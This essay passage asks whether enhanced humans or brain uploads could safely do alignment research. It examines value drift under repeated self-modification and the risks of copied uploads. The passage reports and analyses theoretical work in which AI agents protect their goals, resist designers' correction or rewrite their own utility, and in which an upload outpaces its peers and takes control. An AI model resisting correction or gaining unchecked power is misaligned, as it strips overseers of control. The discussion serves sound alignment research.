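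Tsien's group replied in 2001 that the mice might be better at learning from pain rather than feeling more of it. The experiments on blocking the receptor suggest that NR2B contributes to lasting pain, but they don't rule out a role for learning. In either case, neither the memory tests nor a test of brief pain revealed the problem, which appeared only some time after researchers injured the animals.

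Other memory enhancements in mice have had different drawbacks. *Genes and signaling pathways involved in memory enhancement in mutant mice* describes mice with an overactive gene for an enzyme called AC1. They were better at recognising objects, but slower to stop fearing a place where they had once received a shock but no longer did. Mice with reduced activity of another enzyme, calcineurin, also learned some things more easily and were slower to lose their fears. If enhancement had a similar effect on a scientist, she might master new ideas quickly but hold on to bad ones for longer. The comparison is loose, because abandoning a theory is very different from losing a fear.

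These experiments support the general expectation that changing one part of an evolved brain will affect other parts. They are a poor guide to how often the effects are serious, because researchers tend to publish striking results and can find only the side effects they test for. Mice also can't report paranoia, and they have no considered values that could drift.

### Are very intelligent people more often ill?

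People born with exceptional ability show whether a human brain can be very intelligent and remain stable. The best-known evidence that high intelligence comes with problems is a survey by Karpinski, Kinase Kolb and colleagues (2018), in *High intelligence*, of 3,715 members of American Mensa, a society for people who have scored in the top 2% on an intelligence test. Scientific American's *Bad News for the Highly Intelligent* reports that 26.7% said they had been diagnosed with a mood disorder, such as depression, and 20% with an anxiety disorder. The survey compared these figures with national averages of about 10% for each. Karpinski and colleagues suggested that highly intelligent people react unusually strongly to stress, which harms both mind and body.

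Mensa members are not typical of highly intelligent people, because they have taken an intelligence test and chosen to join a society for people who score highly. Parents and teachers often have a child tested because they have noticed a problem, so troubled children are more likely to find out that they qualify.

This could produce the survey's result even if intelligence had no effect on mental health. Suppose that 10% of 100,000 highly intelligent people have a mood disorder, the same rate as everyone else. If 3% of those with a disorder and 1% of the others join Mensa, it gains 300 members with a disorder and 900 without one. A quarter of its members would have a mood disorder, close to what the survey found. The comparison with the national average may also have been unfair. The survey asked whether members had ever received a diagnosis, and large American interview studies find that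 about 20% of adults meet the criteria for a mood disorder at some point in their lives.

In *High intelligence is not associated with a greater propensity*, Williams, Peyre and colleagues (2022) avoided the problem by using UK Biobank, a health study of about half a million volunteers who took cognitive tests regardless of their ability. They compared 16,137 people who scored at least two standard deviations above the British average with 236,273 people in the middle range. The high-scoring group had 31% lower odds of an anxiety disorder and 33% lower odds of post-traumatic stress disorder, and did not differ significantly in any other mental disorder. The high scorers did have more allergies, as the Mensa members had, and were much more often short-sighted.

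This study is weak evidence on the most severe disorders. UK Biobank volunteers are healthier than the general population, and few of them have a disorder such as schizophrenia. *A cross-disorder PRS-pheWAS of 5 major psychiatric disorders in UK Biobank* covers a separate analysis of 334,976 participants, of whom only 132 reported having schizophrenia and 439 bipolar disorder. About 6% of the participants Williams and colleagues examined were in the high-scoring group. If schizophrenia were equally common inside and outside a group of that size, only about 8 of the 132 people with schizophrenia would be in it, too few to reveal a moderate difference in risk.

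*Cognitive Abilities and Educational Attainment as Antecedents of Mental Disorders* (Nordmo, Sunde and colleagues, 2025) covers 272,351 men, nearly all those born in Norway between 1970 and 1979, who took the army's ability test at about 18. The share who received a mental-health diagnosis from a doctor between the ages of 36 and 40 fell steadily from 30% in the lowest of nine ability groups to 10% in the highest, which contained roughly the top 4%. No disorder clearly became more common at the top.

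The pattern was weaker but still present when Nordmo and colleagues compared brothers, so differences between families cannot fully explain it. Among brothers, each extra 15 IQ points went with 19% lower odds of any disorder and 29% lower odds of psychosis. Raising someone's IQ might not have the same effect, though. Early mental illness could lower a boy's test score as well as his later health, and intelligent people may stay healthier because they get better jobs. The study also covers only men, at ages when many cases of psychosis have already begun, and some intelligent men may have avoided seeing a doctor.

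Bipolar disorder is the most likely exception. Nordmo and colleagues found only a weak link between it and ability. *Non-Cognitive Specificities of Intellectually Gifted Children and Adolescents*, a 2023 review, describes two studies that followed children into adulthood and found a higher risk of bipolar disorder among the more able. One defined high ability as an IQ above 115, well below the level an alignment programme would want, and the other used Swedish school records, which reflect more than intelligence. The possible link still matters because early mania can make someone energetic, productive and far too confident, and colleagues might mistake this for a successful enhancement.

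### What the genes suggest

Genetic studies are the most relevant evidence for reprogenetics, since choosing embryos for intelligence also changes any other trait that the same variants affect. A genetic correlation measures this overlap. It is 1 if the variants that raise one trait all raise the other in proportion, −1 if they all lower it in proportion, and 0 if they have no overall tendency to raise or lower it. Large studies, including a 2018 analysis of about 270,000 people by Jeanne Savage and colleagues, found a genetic correlation between intelligence and schizophrenia of around −0.2, and between intelligence and autism of around 0.2. The correlation with bipolar disorder is close to zero.

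Selecting for intelligence should therefore slightly reduce the risk of schizophrenia and slightly raise the chance of autism. To see how much, suppose each standard deviation of IQ gained by selection lowers the underlying tendency to schizophrenia by 0.2 standard deviations and raises the tendency to autism by the same amount. Suppose also that 1% of people have schizophrenia and 2% are autistic.

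| Gain from selection | Schizophrenia | Autism |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 2% |
| 5 IQ points | 0.8% | 2.3% |
| 50 IQ points | 0.1% | 8% |

The changes are tiny for the gain that ordinary embryo selection could produce, but large for the 50 points that Benson-Tilsen hopes to reach. A correlation that is harmless at 5 points can substantially change what sort of people a programme produces at 50. Geneticists could reduce this effect by avoiding variants linked to both traits, if enough others were available. The last row may be badly wrong, because it assumes that the same correlations hold for genomes unlike any that researchers have studied. Autism is also not a loss of sound perception or reasoning, and many autistic people do excellent research.

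Some of the apparent health benefits of intelligence may come from education. *Genetically predicted education attainment in relation to somatic and mental health* used genetic variants linked to intelligence to estimate how intelligence affects disease. It found associations with eleven conditions, including insomnia and suicide attempts, but only the association with schizophrenia remained after it adjusted for variants linked to education. Someone who became more intelligent after finishing her education might therefore gain less protection than the population studies suggest.

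### From moderate gains to repeated changes

The population studies give good reason to doubt that intelligence in the normal human range drives people mad. This strengthens the case for embryo selection, because the child's brain would develop as a whole, as naturally intelligent people's brains do. It is much weaker evidence that changing an adult's brain would be safe. People with a natural IQ of 145 can be stable, but that doesn't show that surgeons or programmers could safely turn another adult's brain into one like theirs.

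The largest proposals also go far beyond anything that has been studied. The high-scoring groups in Britain and Norway consist mostly of people about two standard deviations above average, while a gain of 50 IQ points would put a child of average parents about 3.3 standard deviations above. Nobody has tested an enhancement of that size in a person, or a long series of changes that each build on the last. Drug trials and patient studies mostly follow one change to one part of the brain, and even then the effects of the Parkinson's drugs on motives took time to become apparent.

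Small trials could not show that a long series of enhancements was safe. If 40 volunteers, the number in the knapsack experiment, tried an enhancement and none had a lasting breakdown, the true risk could still be as high as 7%, at 95% confidence. If ten successive changes each carried that risk, only about half of the people who made them would avoid a breakdown. For someone like Ines to have a 90% chance of getting through forty changes without one, the risk of each could be no more than about 0.26%. Showing this for one change would take about 1,140 volunteers with no breakdowns, and testing the fortieth would require volunteers who had already been through the other thirty-nine.

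## Would a person's values survive repeated self-modification?

A volunteer could go through forty changes to her mind without a breakdown and still end up with different values. A trial that counted only breakdowns would record her as a success. Ines's proof is useful only if she still wants an AI that is good for people, and she could stop wanting that while her memory, mood and reasoning all tested as normal.

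### Drift and growth

A change of values is drift only if the earlier self would reject it on reflection. Suppose that at twenty-five Ines mainly wanted to win prizes, and at thirty-five she mainly wanted to prevent a catastrophe. If someone had explained the reasons to her at twenty-five, she would probably have agreed that the later aim was better, so this change is growth. But suppose that after her twentieth self-modification she finds human lives unimportant compared with beautiful mathematics. This is drift, because no explanation would have persuaded her earlier self to accept it.

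Many cases would be harder to classify. The earlier Ines has to understand her later self's reasons before she can accept or reject them. If understanding them requires a better memory and thirty new concepts, she can judge them fairly only after being enhanced, when she is no longer the earlier Ines.

How Ines came to change her mind also matters. Suppose the altered Ines decides that animal suffering matters as much as human suffering. That looks like growth if an argument convinced her, and like drift if an edit made her react more strongly to any sign of pain. The cause may also be mixed, since she may have dismissed the argument years ago and found it convincing only after the edit. A direct change to the brain isn't always drift, either. Someone who takes an antidepressant and starts caring about her friends again will usually call it a recovery.

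The earlier self can also be wrong. A slaveholder in 1800 might have rejected abolition even after long reflection, and few people today would want him to have kept his values. Drift can therefore make a person better. But Ines's colleagues trusted her because of the values she had when they scanned her. If those values change in a way nobody can explain, her colleagues lose that reason for trusting her.

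### How a gain in ability could change what she wants

Ines sets out to edit only her memory and reasoning, but the brain doesn't keep these separate from what she cares about. In 2007, Michael Koenigs, Liane Young and colleagues reported on six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region above the eyes that helps to connect emotion with decisions. Their general intelligence was normal, and they answered many moral questions much as other people do. But they were more willing to approve of directly harming one person to save several, for example by smothering a baby whose crying would give away a group in hiding. Six patients are very few, and their injuries were large, but moral judgement can evidently change while general intelligence does not. Dopamine drugs likewise changed some Parkinson's patients' motives without changing their general intelligence.

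New abilities could change Ines's motives even if no edit targeted her emotions. Most people feel more for one child they can see than for a million they read about, partly because nobody can picture a million. If Ines could picture a million, the colleague in front of her might seem to matter much less. Thinking faster could also make her care less about her colleagues. At a hundred times human speed, a five-minute chat would feel to her like more than eight hours. She would probably have fewer of these chats, and people tend to grow less fond of those they rarely talk to.

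A person who repeatedly modifies her own mind judges each new change with the mind that the last one produced. If her seventh change makes her slightly less troubled by hurting people, she will judge the eighth by a slightly lower standard. She might notice this if she remembered the old standard and still cared about it, but the seventh change may have made her care about it less.

### Why a rational mind would protect its goals

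According to a well-known argument, a sufficiently rational mind wouldn't let self-modification change its values. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The basic AI drives* (2008) that almost all advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. A system judges a proposed change by its current goals, and it would achieve those goals less well if its later self pursued different ones. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), published on his website Self-Aware Systems, a chess-playing robot resists being made to value checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

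Ines has the same reason to protect her values, but she has no explicit goal to protect. In a talk published by Self-Aware Systems in 2009, Omohundro predicted that self-improving systems would want to clarify their goals, because a machine that values both chess and checkers has to weigh one against the other. Ines cares about honesty, her friends, mathematics and the survival of humanity, but she has never decided how much of one she would give up for another. A utility function gives every possible outcome a number for how desirable it is, and many different utility functions would fit everything she has done so far. If she chose one and built it into herself, she would settle questions that her old values had left open, so even an attempt to protect her values could change them.

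Omohundro also described cases in which a system would willingly change its goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated one might give up some of its goals to avoid destruction. Ines could face a similar choice if she expected another laboratory to release a dangerous AI within a year. By her present values, it might be right to risk becoming a somewhat worse person to be able to prevent the release. Time pressure could therefore lead even a careful person to accept some drift.

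*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) formalizes Omohundro's argument. In its model, an agent acts on the world at each step and also chooses either its goals or its rule for acting at the next step. The paper proves results for three ways the agent could judge the future.

| How the agent judges a change | What it does | Human comparison |
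|---|---|---|
| By the goals it will have afterwards | Gives itself goals that anything would satisfy | Lowering your standards so that you can't fail |
| By its present goals, assuming that it will go on acting as it does now | Has no preference between safe and harmful changes | Giving up sleep to get more work done, and forgetting that a tired person will do the work |
| By its present goals, foreseeing that it will act differently | Makes only changes that are harmless by its present goals | Throwing out the whisky because you know what you will want tonight |

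Everitt and colleagues give the example of a chess program of the first kind that is rewarded for winning. It finds a bug that lets it replace its goal with one that gives every outcome the highest score, and it then has no reason to play well. A program of the last kind could find the same bug but wouldn't use it, because it would predict losing games and judge those losses by its current goal of winning. Bill Hibbard's earlier paper, *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), proved that an agent would leave its goals alone if it changed itself only when the change was a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues dropped that condition, so their result holds even if the agent chooses arbitrarily between equally good options.

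The proof assumes an agent that always chooses the best available action by its own beliefs and goals, and correctly foresees how each change to itself will affect its behaviour. It also assumes that a change has no direct effect on the outside world or on how well events there meet the agent's goals. Ines could satisfy part of this by making a habit of asking what her current self would think of the person a change would produce. But she can't reliably predict who that person will be, because nobody knows enough about the brain.

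Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that fully met the conditions would resist its designers if they had given it the wrong goals and wanted to correct them. If its goals were meant to improve as it learned, it might change itself to stop the learning. Perfect protection of her values would have prevented Ines's growth between twenty-five and thirty-five as well as her later drift. She needs a way to allow the growth but block the drift, which the theorem doesn't provide.

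### Gandhi and the murder pills

A person's values can drift a long way even if they know exactly what each change does. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gives an example in *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*. Gandhi refuses a million dollars to take a pill that would turn him into an unstoppable murderer, because he doesn't want people to die. He then accepts the same money to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to murder, because he would still be extremely peaceful and could save lives by giving the money to charity.

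Suppose the original Gandhi is willing to go down to 95% of his reluctance but no further, so he takes five pills. The Gandhi at 95% then decides whether to take a sixth. He cares slightly less about pacifism and doesn't mind going down to 90%. If every Gandhi is comfortable with a version of himself five points lower, the Gandhi at 90% will accept 85%, and so on. After a hundred pills, he has a hundred million dollars and no reluctance left. The original Gandhi would have refused that bargain at once, but each of the twenty Gandhis along the way took only the five pills he thought acceptable.

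Everitt and colleagues' far-sighted agent would avoid this trap. It would foresee that the Gandhi at 95% would keep going, and would count everything that followed as a consequence of taking the early pills. But if it refused every pill, it would give up five million dollars it could have had almost safely. Alexander's solution is for Gandhi to bind himself in advance. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, who would destroy them if he took more than five pills. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence, after the economist Thomas Schelling. The exact number is fairly arbitrary, but the limit works as long as Gandhi can make himself keep to it. The friend's help is important because the Gandhi at 95% will want to move the fence to 90%.

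The same thing can happen without pills. Alexander describes playing the computer game *Civilization* on a work night. At midnight he decides to play for ten more minutes, because the next ten minutes matter much more to him than slightly later ones. At 12:10 he makes the same decision for the same reason, and he is still playing at sunrise. Ines could easily treat "one more change" the same way, even if none of the changes affected her values.

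She is worse off than Gandhi in two ways. He knows how each pill will affect his values, but she doesn't know how each change will affect hers. He also takes the pills for money, which he could stop wanting, while she needs the added ability to solve the problem she was scanned to work on. If she is still stuck after the fifth change, she has as good a reason to make a sixth as she had to make the first.

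### Adding up the steps

How far small, unnoticed shifts would move Ines's values depends mainly on whether the shifts cancel out. In a simple model, one of her values is a position on a line. It starts at 0, and each change moves it 0.05 units. The original Ines would reject the result if it moved more than 1 unit from 0.

If each step is equally likely to go either way, most of the movement cancels. The typical distance from the start grows with the square root of the number of steps, so after 100 changes it is

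0.05 × √100 = 0.5.

If every step goes in the same direction, the distance is 0.05 × 100 = 5, ten times as far. The table also includes a slight lean, in which 55% of the steps go in one direction and 45% go in the other.

| Changes | Typical drift, random directions | Average shift, 55% one way | Drift, all one way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.32 | 0.2 | 2 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 400 | 1 | 2 | 20 |
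| 10,000 | 5 | 50 | 500 |

If each change a person makes to her mind is slightly more likely to shift her values in one direction than the other, say 55 to 45, the bias would be nearly impossible to notice in the first few dozen changes. Over forty changes, it hardly matters. By 400, it has shifted her values twice as far as chance typically would, and the gap keeps growing with further changes.

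There are good reasons to expect Ines's edits to shift her values somewhat in one direction. She chooses every edit for the same purpose, to be better at her research. If better concentration tends to reduce patience with other people, most of her edits will make her a little less patient, and none will be aimed at restoring her patience. Edits that make her keener on changing herself will also lead to more further edits than those that make her more cautious. Selecting among copies of her could add another bias.

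Even purely random drift is more dangerous than it appears from the table, because she has more than one value. If twenty values each drift at random in this way, there is about a 51% chance that at least one has moved more than 1 unit after 100 changes. For example, she might keep her honesty, curiosity and courage but lose her concern for strangers.

Small corrections could help a great deal. Suppose all the steps go in the same direction, but after each change something pulls her a tenth of the way back to where she started. The drift then levels off at about 0.45 units and never gets near 5. The pull has to be towards her original values, though. If she only compares herself with the person she was before the latest change, she will find a difference of 0.05 every time and see nothing to worry about.

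### Small mistakes that grow

Everitt and colleagues' proof assumes an agent that always chooses perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. They considered agents that have slightly wrong goals, hold slightly mistaken beliefs about the world, care too little about the future, or sometimes choose an option slightly worse than the best.

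The first three kinds do no worse when they can modify themselves. An agent with slightly wrong goals protects them as carefully as it would protect the right ones, so the error stays the same size. This is good news for enhancement, because nobody starts with perfect values. If Ines made only these kinds of mistake, small flaws in her character would stay small.

Slightly bad choices are different. Suppose that an agent's choices at the start may cost it no more than a small amount *ε* of everything it hopes to achieve. It also values each later step at a fraction *γ* of the one before, so a loss *t* steps away counts for only *γ*ᵗ as much today. It can therefore accept a change that will later cost it as much as

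*ε* / *γ*ᵗ,

until nothing is left to lose. If *γ* is 0.9, this worst case grows tenfold about every 22 steps. An error that begins at 0.1% of the greatest possible value could reach 1% after 22 steps, 10% after 44 and all of it after 66.

An agent that couldn't modify itself would make the same small error at every step, so it would never do much worse than at the start. A self-modifying agent can hand its later decisions to a version of itself that chooses badly. Because it tolerates small errors, it can also accept a change that would be catastrophic in some unusual situation, provided that situation is unlikely enough.

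This is a limit on how badly things could go, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would reach it. They assume that the agent can make any change it likes and that nobody else can correct it. The growth also depends on discounting the future. With *γ* at 0.99, the worst case takes about 230 steps to grow tenfold, and it doesn't grow at all if the agent cares equally about every step. A person who cares as much about distant harm as about immediate harm would therefore be safer, but people tend to put the near future first, especially when racing against a deadline. Nothing guarantees that a person's mistakes stay below some small *ε* either, so the worst case for Ines could be worse than the formula gives.

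### Trusting someone you can't predict

A self-modifying mind also has to trust a successor that may be cleverer than it is. The best-known difficulty comes from a theorem that the logician Martin Löb proved in 1955, and is the subject of MIRI's *Benja Fallenstein on the Löbian Obstacle to Self-Modifying Systems* (2013). Suppose that an AI builds a successor only if it can prove that the successor is safe, and that the successor likewise acts only when it has proved that an action is safe. The AI could try to prove the successor safe by reasoning that whatever the successor proves is true, so its actions will be safe.

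But if the successor uses the same rules of proof, trusting it means assuming that those rules never prove anything false. By Löb's theorem, a consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove this about itself. The AI could trust a successor with weaker rules, but then each generation could prove less than the one before. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, which reports research by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, describes this problem for agents that approve building others much like themselves.

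The theorem doesn't apply directly to Ines, who doesn't reason by fixed formal rules. In an online discussion, one critic of this research pointed out that people trust their colleagues' judgement, and their own future judgement, without proving anything. A researcher who had worked on the obstacle replied by imagining the critic as an upload who tried to reach superintelligence through billions of small changes, judging each by careful human reasoning. The researcher expected the upload to end up with very different values or stop working, unless it realised how certain it needed to be about each change and gave up.

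Much of this disagreement depends on the number of changes. To have a 90% chance of making a billion changes without a serious mistake, the upload would have to keep the risk per change to about one in ten billion. No human judgement is that reliable. For forty changes, the limit is about 0.26% per change, the same as for breakdowns, and careful people might conceivably stay below it. The formal problem is therefore a serious objection to an upload who wants to become superintelligent by her own efforts, but a much weaker one to a researcher who makes a few changes and stops.

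*Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) starts from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong's observation that Löb's theorem doesn't hold for agents that reason in probabilities. On the paper's definition, an earlier self trusts a later self if it wouldn't modify the later self given the chance. The paper sketches proofs that certain idealised agents trust their later selves.

The first proof by Demski and colleagues concerns an agent that plans all its future decisions at once. It assumes that the world is "fair", meaning that success depends on what the agent does and not on how it thinks. Ines's world might not be fair, since her colleagues might distrust her just for altering her brain. The researchers also find the result unsatisfying, because an agent that has already made every decision doesn't need to trust anyone. A useful proof would have to cover agents that can't predict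 what their later selves will decide.

A further proof covers agents that make one decision at a time, but it needs the additional assumption that an agent's separate decisions don't work against each other. The paper describes the resulting trust as resting on a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" that the agent's own decisions are good. Similarly, Ines can trust her later self if she assumes it will judge well, but she needs to find out whether it will.

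### Would her approval prove anything?

People's values change throughout their lives, and they usually think they have improved. One commenter on Yudkowsky's 2009 warning suggested that people would be as happy with changes caused by an upgrade as they tend to be with ordinary ones. This may well be true, but it isn't reassuring, because someone who had lost all concern for strangers might also be happy about it. Another commenter gave the more extreme example of a person who deleted her own intelligence and wouldn't regret it either.

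Ines's approval of her new values is only weak evidence that they grew rather than drifted. Suppose that people whose values have grown approve of the result 99% of the time, and people whose values have drifted approve 95% of the time. If growth and drift seemed equally likely beforehand, her approval raises the probability of growth from 50% to 51%. Her disapproval would be more informative because it is five times as likely after drift as after growth, so colleagues should take her regrets seriously even though they should largely discount her satisfaction.

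In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul gives a well-known example of the same problem. She imagines that all your friends have become vampires and tell you that it is wonderful. You can't know what it is like without becoming one. Your friends do know, so their reports are some evidence, but you can't tell how much of their enthusiasm comes from that knowledge and how much is a result of the change itself.

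People can't rely on their own predictions of how they will change. In 2013, Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson reported studies of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. At every age, people said that their personalities, values and preferences had changed a good deal over the previous ten years, yet expected them to change much less over the next ten. If people underestimate ordinary change, someone editing their own brain will probably underestimate the effects of doing so.

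The objection from ordinary life has some force. If Ines's values changed no more than most people's do between thirty and fifty, few people would call it a catastrophe, and demanding that she stay exactly the same would be unfair. But ordinary change usually happens slowly, among friends who notice it and object, in a brain that stays within the human range. At a hundred times human speed, Ines would go through twenty years of experience in about ten weeks.

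### Watching her own mind

A person might be able to notice their values drifting and correct them. *Aligning Superintelligent Humans* (2026), an essay on enhancing people through brain-computer interfaces, claims that individuals can have much more control over where their values drift than laboratories will have over future AIs. Developers don't understand the inner workings of the AI systems they produce, while people have some direct awareness of their own thoughts and feelings. The essay predicts that values become more stable as people get better at introspection, and that a more intelligent person who knows neuroscience well would be better at introspection.

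The essay acknowledges that few people try this and that most people's values are not very stable, especially when they have just gained power. Noticing a problem does not always help. For example, someone with depression may want to enjoy the things she used to enjoy but not know how. The essay also mentions a patient who could activate an electrode in her own brain and neglected everything else to keep pressing the button. It argues that most such traps would be disabling, and so less dangerous to others, than traps that left a person fully capable, as a loss of empathy for outsiders might.

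The essay suggests keeping introspection possible by repeatedly passing the added computing's intermediate results back through living neurons, so that people could learn to sense them as they sense their own thoughts. It offers no evidence that they could. The proposal also depends on people knowing their own values accurately, which experiments give reason to doubt. In 2012, Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg asked 160 people how far they agreed with a series of moral statements, then used a trick questionnaire to reverse the meaning of two of them. When they read their answers back, 69% of the volunteers accepted at least one reversed statement as their own view, and many argued for the opposite of what they had first said. Ines would probably hold her deepest commitments more firmly than a passer-by holds a survey opinion. Still, if people can miss a complete reversal within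 minutes, they could easily miss a gradual shift over forty changes.

People who modify themselves also have less of an advantage over AI developers than it first seems. Developers can't feel what an AI wants, but they can run it thousands of times, compare it with saved versions and look at its internal activity. An upload could use the same methods on herself and combine them with introspection, which would give her an advantage over both a living person and an AI. Someone with an implant in a living brain could use only some of these methods.

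The outcome then depends heavily on who is enhanced first. The essay proposes choosing people with long careers of helping others, strong introspection, signs of empathy and good reports from friends and relatives, and enhancing several of them so that no one is alone. In the comments, its author admits to having no principled way to choose people whose values would last. One commenter puts more weight on honesty and a record of keeping promises to their own disadvantage without expecting a reward, because kindness alone could develop into something dangerous. In the commenter's example, a mind that cared about happiness in general might decide to replace existing people with happier beings, which a promise to protect existing people would rule out. The author replies that a kind mind probably wouldn't kill anyone for that purpose. This reply is a guess, since nobody has observed such a mind,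 and a promise would also protect people only if the later self still cared about keeping it.

The same commenter compares the problem to staying in love with someone over many years, since couples often remain committed while both of them change a great deal. But Ines would be changing alone, and would have to go on caring about people who could no longer follow her work or be her equals.

### Agar's objection

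The philosopher Nicholas Agar thinks this separation is a reason to reject radical enhancement, by which he means raising abilities far beyond what is possible for people now. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he argues that some experiences, such as human friendships, sport, work and family life, are valuable to beings like us but might not be valuable to radically enhanced beings. Someone with vastly greater abilities might lose interest in them, and might be right to do so given what she had become, but it doesn't follow that people today have a reason to become like her.

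His later book, *Truly Human Enhancement* (2014), calls a change transformative if it causes a person to value many of her experiences, beliefs and achievements very differently and also gives her good grounds for doing so. A person's values can therefore drift without her making any mistake. The altered Ines could reason perfectly, judge correctly that human life has little to offer her, and still have lost what her earlier self most wanted to keep.

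Agar's objection is mainly about what is good for the person being enhanced, so it doesn't settle whether she would be dangerous. People can care about beings whose lives they wouldn't want and whose interests they don't share, as vets do for animals and parents do for babies. A volunteer might also accept the loss for the sake of others, as a soldier accepts the risk of death. Agar also supports moderate enhancement, so his argument doesn't count against researchers who become only slightly more intelligent than Einstein.

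It is more troubling for Ines because aligning an AI means giving it ends that are good for people, and someone has to judge what those are. A vet needs to know that a dog is healthy and free from pain, but Ines would be helping to decide what kind of future billions of people should have. If she no longer saw the point of friendship or family life, she could wish everyone well and still leave out much of what they live for.

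## What new dangers arise when uploads copy and edit themselves?

Unlike a living person, an upload could make a thousand copies of herself, change each one differently and keep whichever did best. This may be the quickest way to improve an upload, because she could become smarter without understanding her own brain. It is also one of the easiest ways to lose track of what she values. Some of the danger is present before anyone edits anything.

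### An upload nobody has edited

An upload of Ines might be slightly wrong, with her memories and voice but too little fear or guilt. Her colleagues would soon notice a stammer, but they might never notice a weaker conscience if nothing in the laboratory tempted her. A cruder emulation could be much further from the original. One participant in an online discussion listed insane or inhuman brain-like systems, generic people, minds like those of brain-damaged patients, and artificial infants as possible results. The main reason for trusting an upload is that the laboratory tested and chose the original person's character, and none of these would have that character.

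Great speed could harm even a perfect copy. At 10,000 times human speed, Ines would live through nine years during one eight-hour working day. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025), a post hopeful about uploads, concedes that such a gap could drive an upload insane, but expects any competent plan to avoid this. The simplest way is to give her company. A computer that can run one upload very fast could run ten at a tenth of the speed for about the same cost, and people lived in small bands for most of human history.

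Running uploads together would probably prevent the worst loneliness, but it wouldn't keep them close to everyone else. Ten people running at 1,000 times human speed would spend eleven months together during each working day outside. They would develop their own jokes, habits and opinions, with little influence from anyone outside.

The first volunteers may also be people who don't mind large risks, because early scanning would probably destroy the brain and might fail. Such people are not the most likely to be careful with their own minds. A laboratory could avoid this by scanning the preserved brains of people who had already died. One commenter therefore suggested handing out Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at conventions for people who plan to have their brains frozen, so that the first uploads would at least have read about the dangers.

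### Would a faithful copy of a decent person be safe?

*3. Uploading*, part of a series of posts on AI and ethics, argues that an uploaded human would not be aligned. The post defines an aligned agent as one that has no selfish desires and wants to survive only so that it can keep helping people. No human is like that, not even a devoted parent. Like Carlsmith, the post's author thinks people are safe around each other largely because society restrains them, which works only while nobody is much more capable than everyone else. The author also thinks few autocrats have served their citizens well, though the people who become autocrats may not be typical.

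Uploads could escape those limits by thinking faster, copying themselves and improving their minds. The post describes a race in which someone who has raised her IQ to 1,000 is at the mercy of a ruthless person who has reached 10,000. It argues that a virtual palace would not satisfy a dictator, because dictators want security and obedience as well as luxury, and rarely dare to retire after making so many enemies. As a remedy, it proposes a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as intelligent as the smartest upload.

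If this is right, the plan for Ines is circular. People want uploads because they can't align a superintelligent AI, but they would need an aligned superintelligence to control the uploads.

But the definition is stricter than Ines's job requires. Surgeons and judges have selfish desires too, yet people trust them with lives because their work is limited and others can stop them. An upload who did research at a few times human speed, on hardware her colleagues controlled, would be in a similar position. The argument is much stronger against an upload who can copy herself freely or has no rival.

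*Alignment as uploading with more steps* starts from its author's confidence that their own upload wouldn't turn against them, and takes this as proof that a more capable mind can be aligned with a less capable one. The post distinguishes two claims. *Weak upload sufficiency* means that a typical upload cares at least a little about its original. For example, if Ines's upload took over the world, the upload would still protect the living Ines and try to give her a good life. *Strong upload sufficiency* means that near-perfect alignment is possible, so the upload could act purely on what Ines wanted before the scan, with no special concern for itself.

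The author is confident in the weak claim and thinks the strong one is roughly true of some people. Both beliefs rest mainly on introspection, and the post mentions ways they could fail. An original who forced her upload to work constantly for no reward might give it a reason to rebel. An upload would also drift away from her original over time, and would have to keep studying her to know what she wanted. The author suspects that strong sufficiency usually decays into weak sufficiency, or sometimes something worse.

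The two posts disagree less than they seem to, because they are about loyalty to different people. An upload of Joseph Stalin could be perfectly loyal to him. *Alignment as uploading with more steps* openly accepts this, since its author favours aligning each AI with one person and doesn't believe there is a single set of human values to align with. Everyone else's safety therefore has to depend on something other than the upload's loyalty.

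In the discussion below the post, the author says that at least ten different people should become uploads once the technology has been well tested, and eventually perhaps everyone. If a few turn out to be evil, the author expects the others to band together and enforce rules, as people do now.

This works only while no upload is stronger than the rest combined. Suppose that eleven uploads start out equal. Ten of them edit themselves cautiously and become 5% more capable each week, while the eleventh takes more risks and gains 10%. After *t* weeks she is

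(1.10 / 1.05)ᵗ

times as capable as any one of the others. This ratio passes 10 in the fiftieth week, and from then on she outweighs all ten together. If capability doesn't simply add up, the date could be much earlier or later, but a small difference in caution would still grow into a large difference in power. *3. Uploading* proposes that a person and all her copies should share a single vote, so that nobody could win an election by copying herself. That would settle how much legal power she had, but the ten cautious uploads would also need the means to enforce the rule.

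### Improvement without understanding

Salamon compares the brain to "spaghetti code", a program so tangled that nobody can safely alter one part. An upload who wanted to redesign herself would first have to untangle it. But Salamon points out that people could improve uploads without understanding them, as evolution did with brains, by trying variations and copying whichever worked.

*Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (Shulman, 2010) describes how an experimenter could make thousands or millions of copies of one upload and teach each in a different way. She would test them, use the best performers as the template for the next generation, delete the rest and start again. She could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. Shulman expects most of these alterations to leave the copies impaired or mentally ill, but a few might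 make them more productive.

It is uncertain how well trial and error would work on uploads. Robin Hanson, who defended simple changes such as adding neurons evenly, has argued that random changes would nearly always damage a brain. A critic who discussed this claim with him replied that some people function well after surgeons remove half of their brain, and reported that Hanson wasn't very confident about it. Recovery from damage doesn't show that improvements would be common, but an experimenter who can tolerate enough failures could still find rare ones.

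Suppose that the laboratory makes 1,000 copies of Ines, gives each a different random edit and sets them all the same research problems. If their scores follow a normal distribution, the best copy will on average score 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Now suppose that the scores have a correlation of −0.1 with concern for other people. This is a weak link, in which differences in concern account for only 1% of the variation in scores. The winner's concern for others will on average differ from the mean by

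−0.1 × 3.24 ≈ −0.32 standard deviations.

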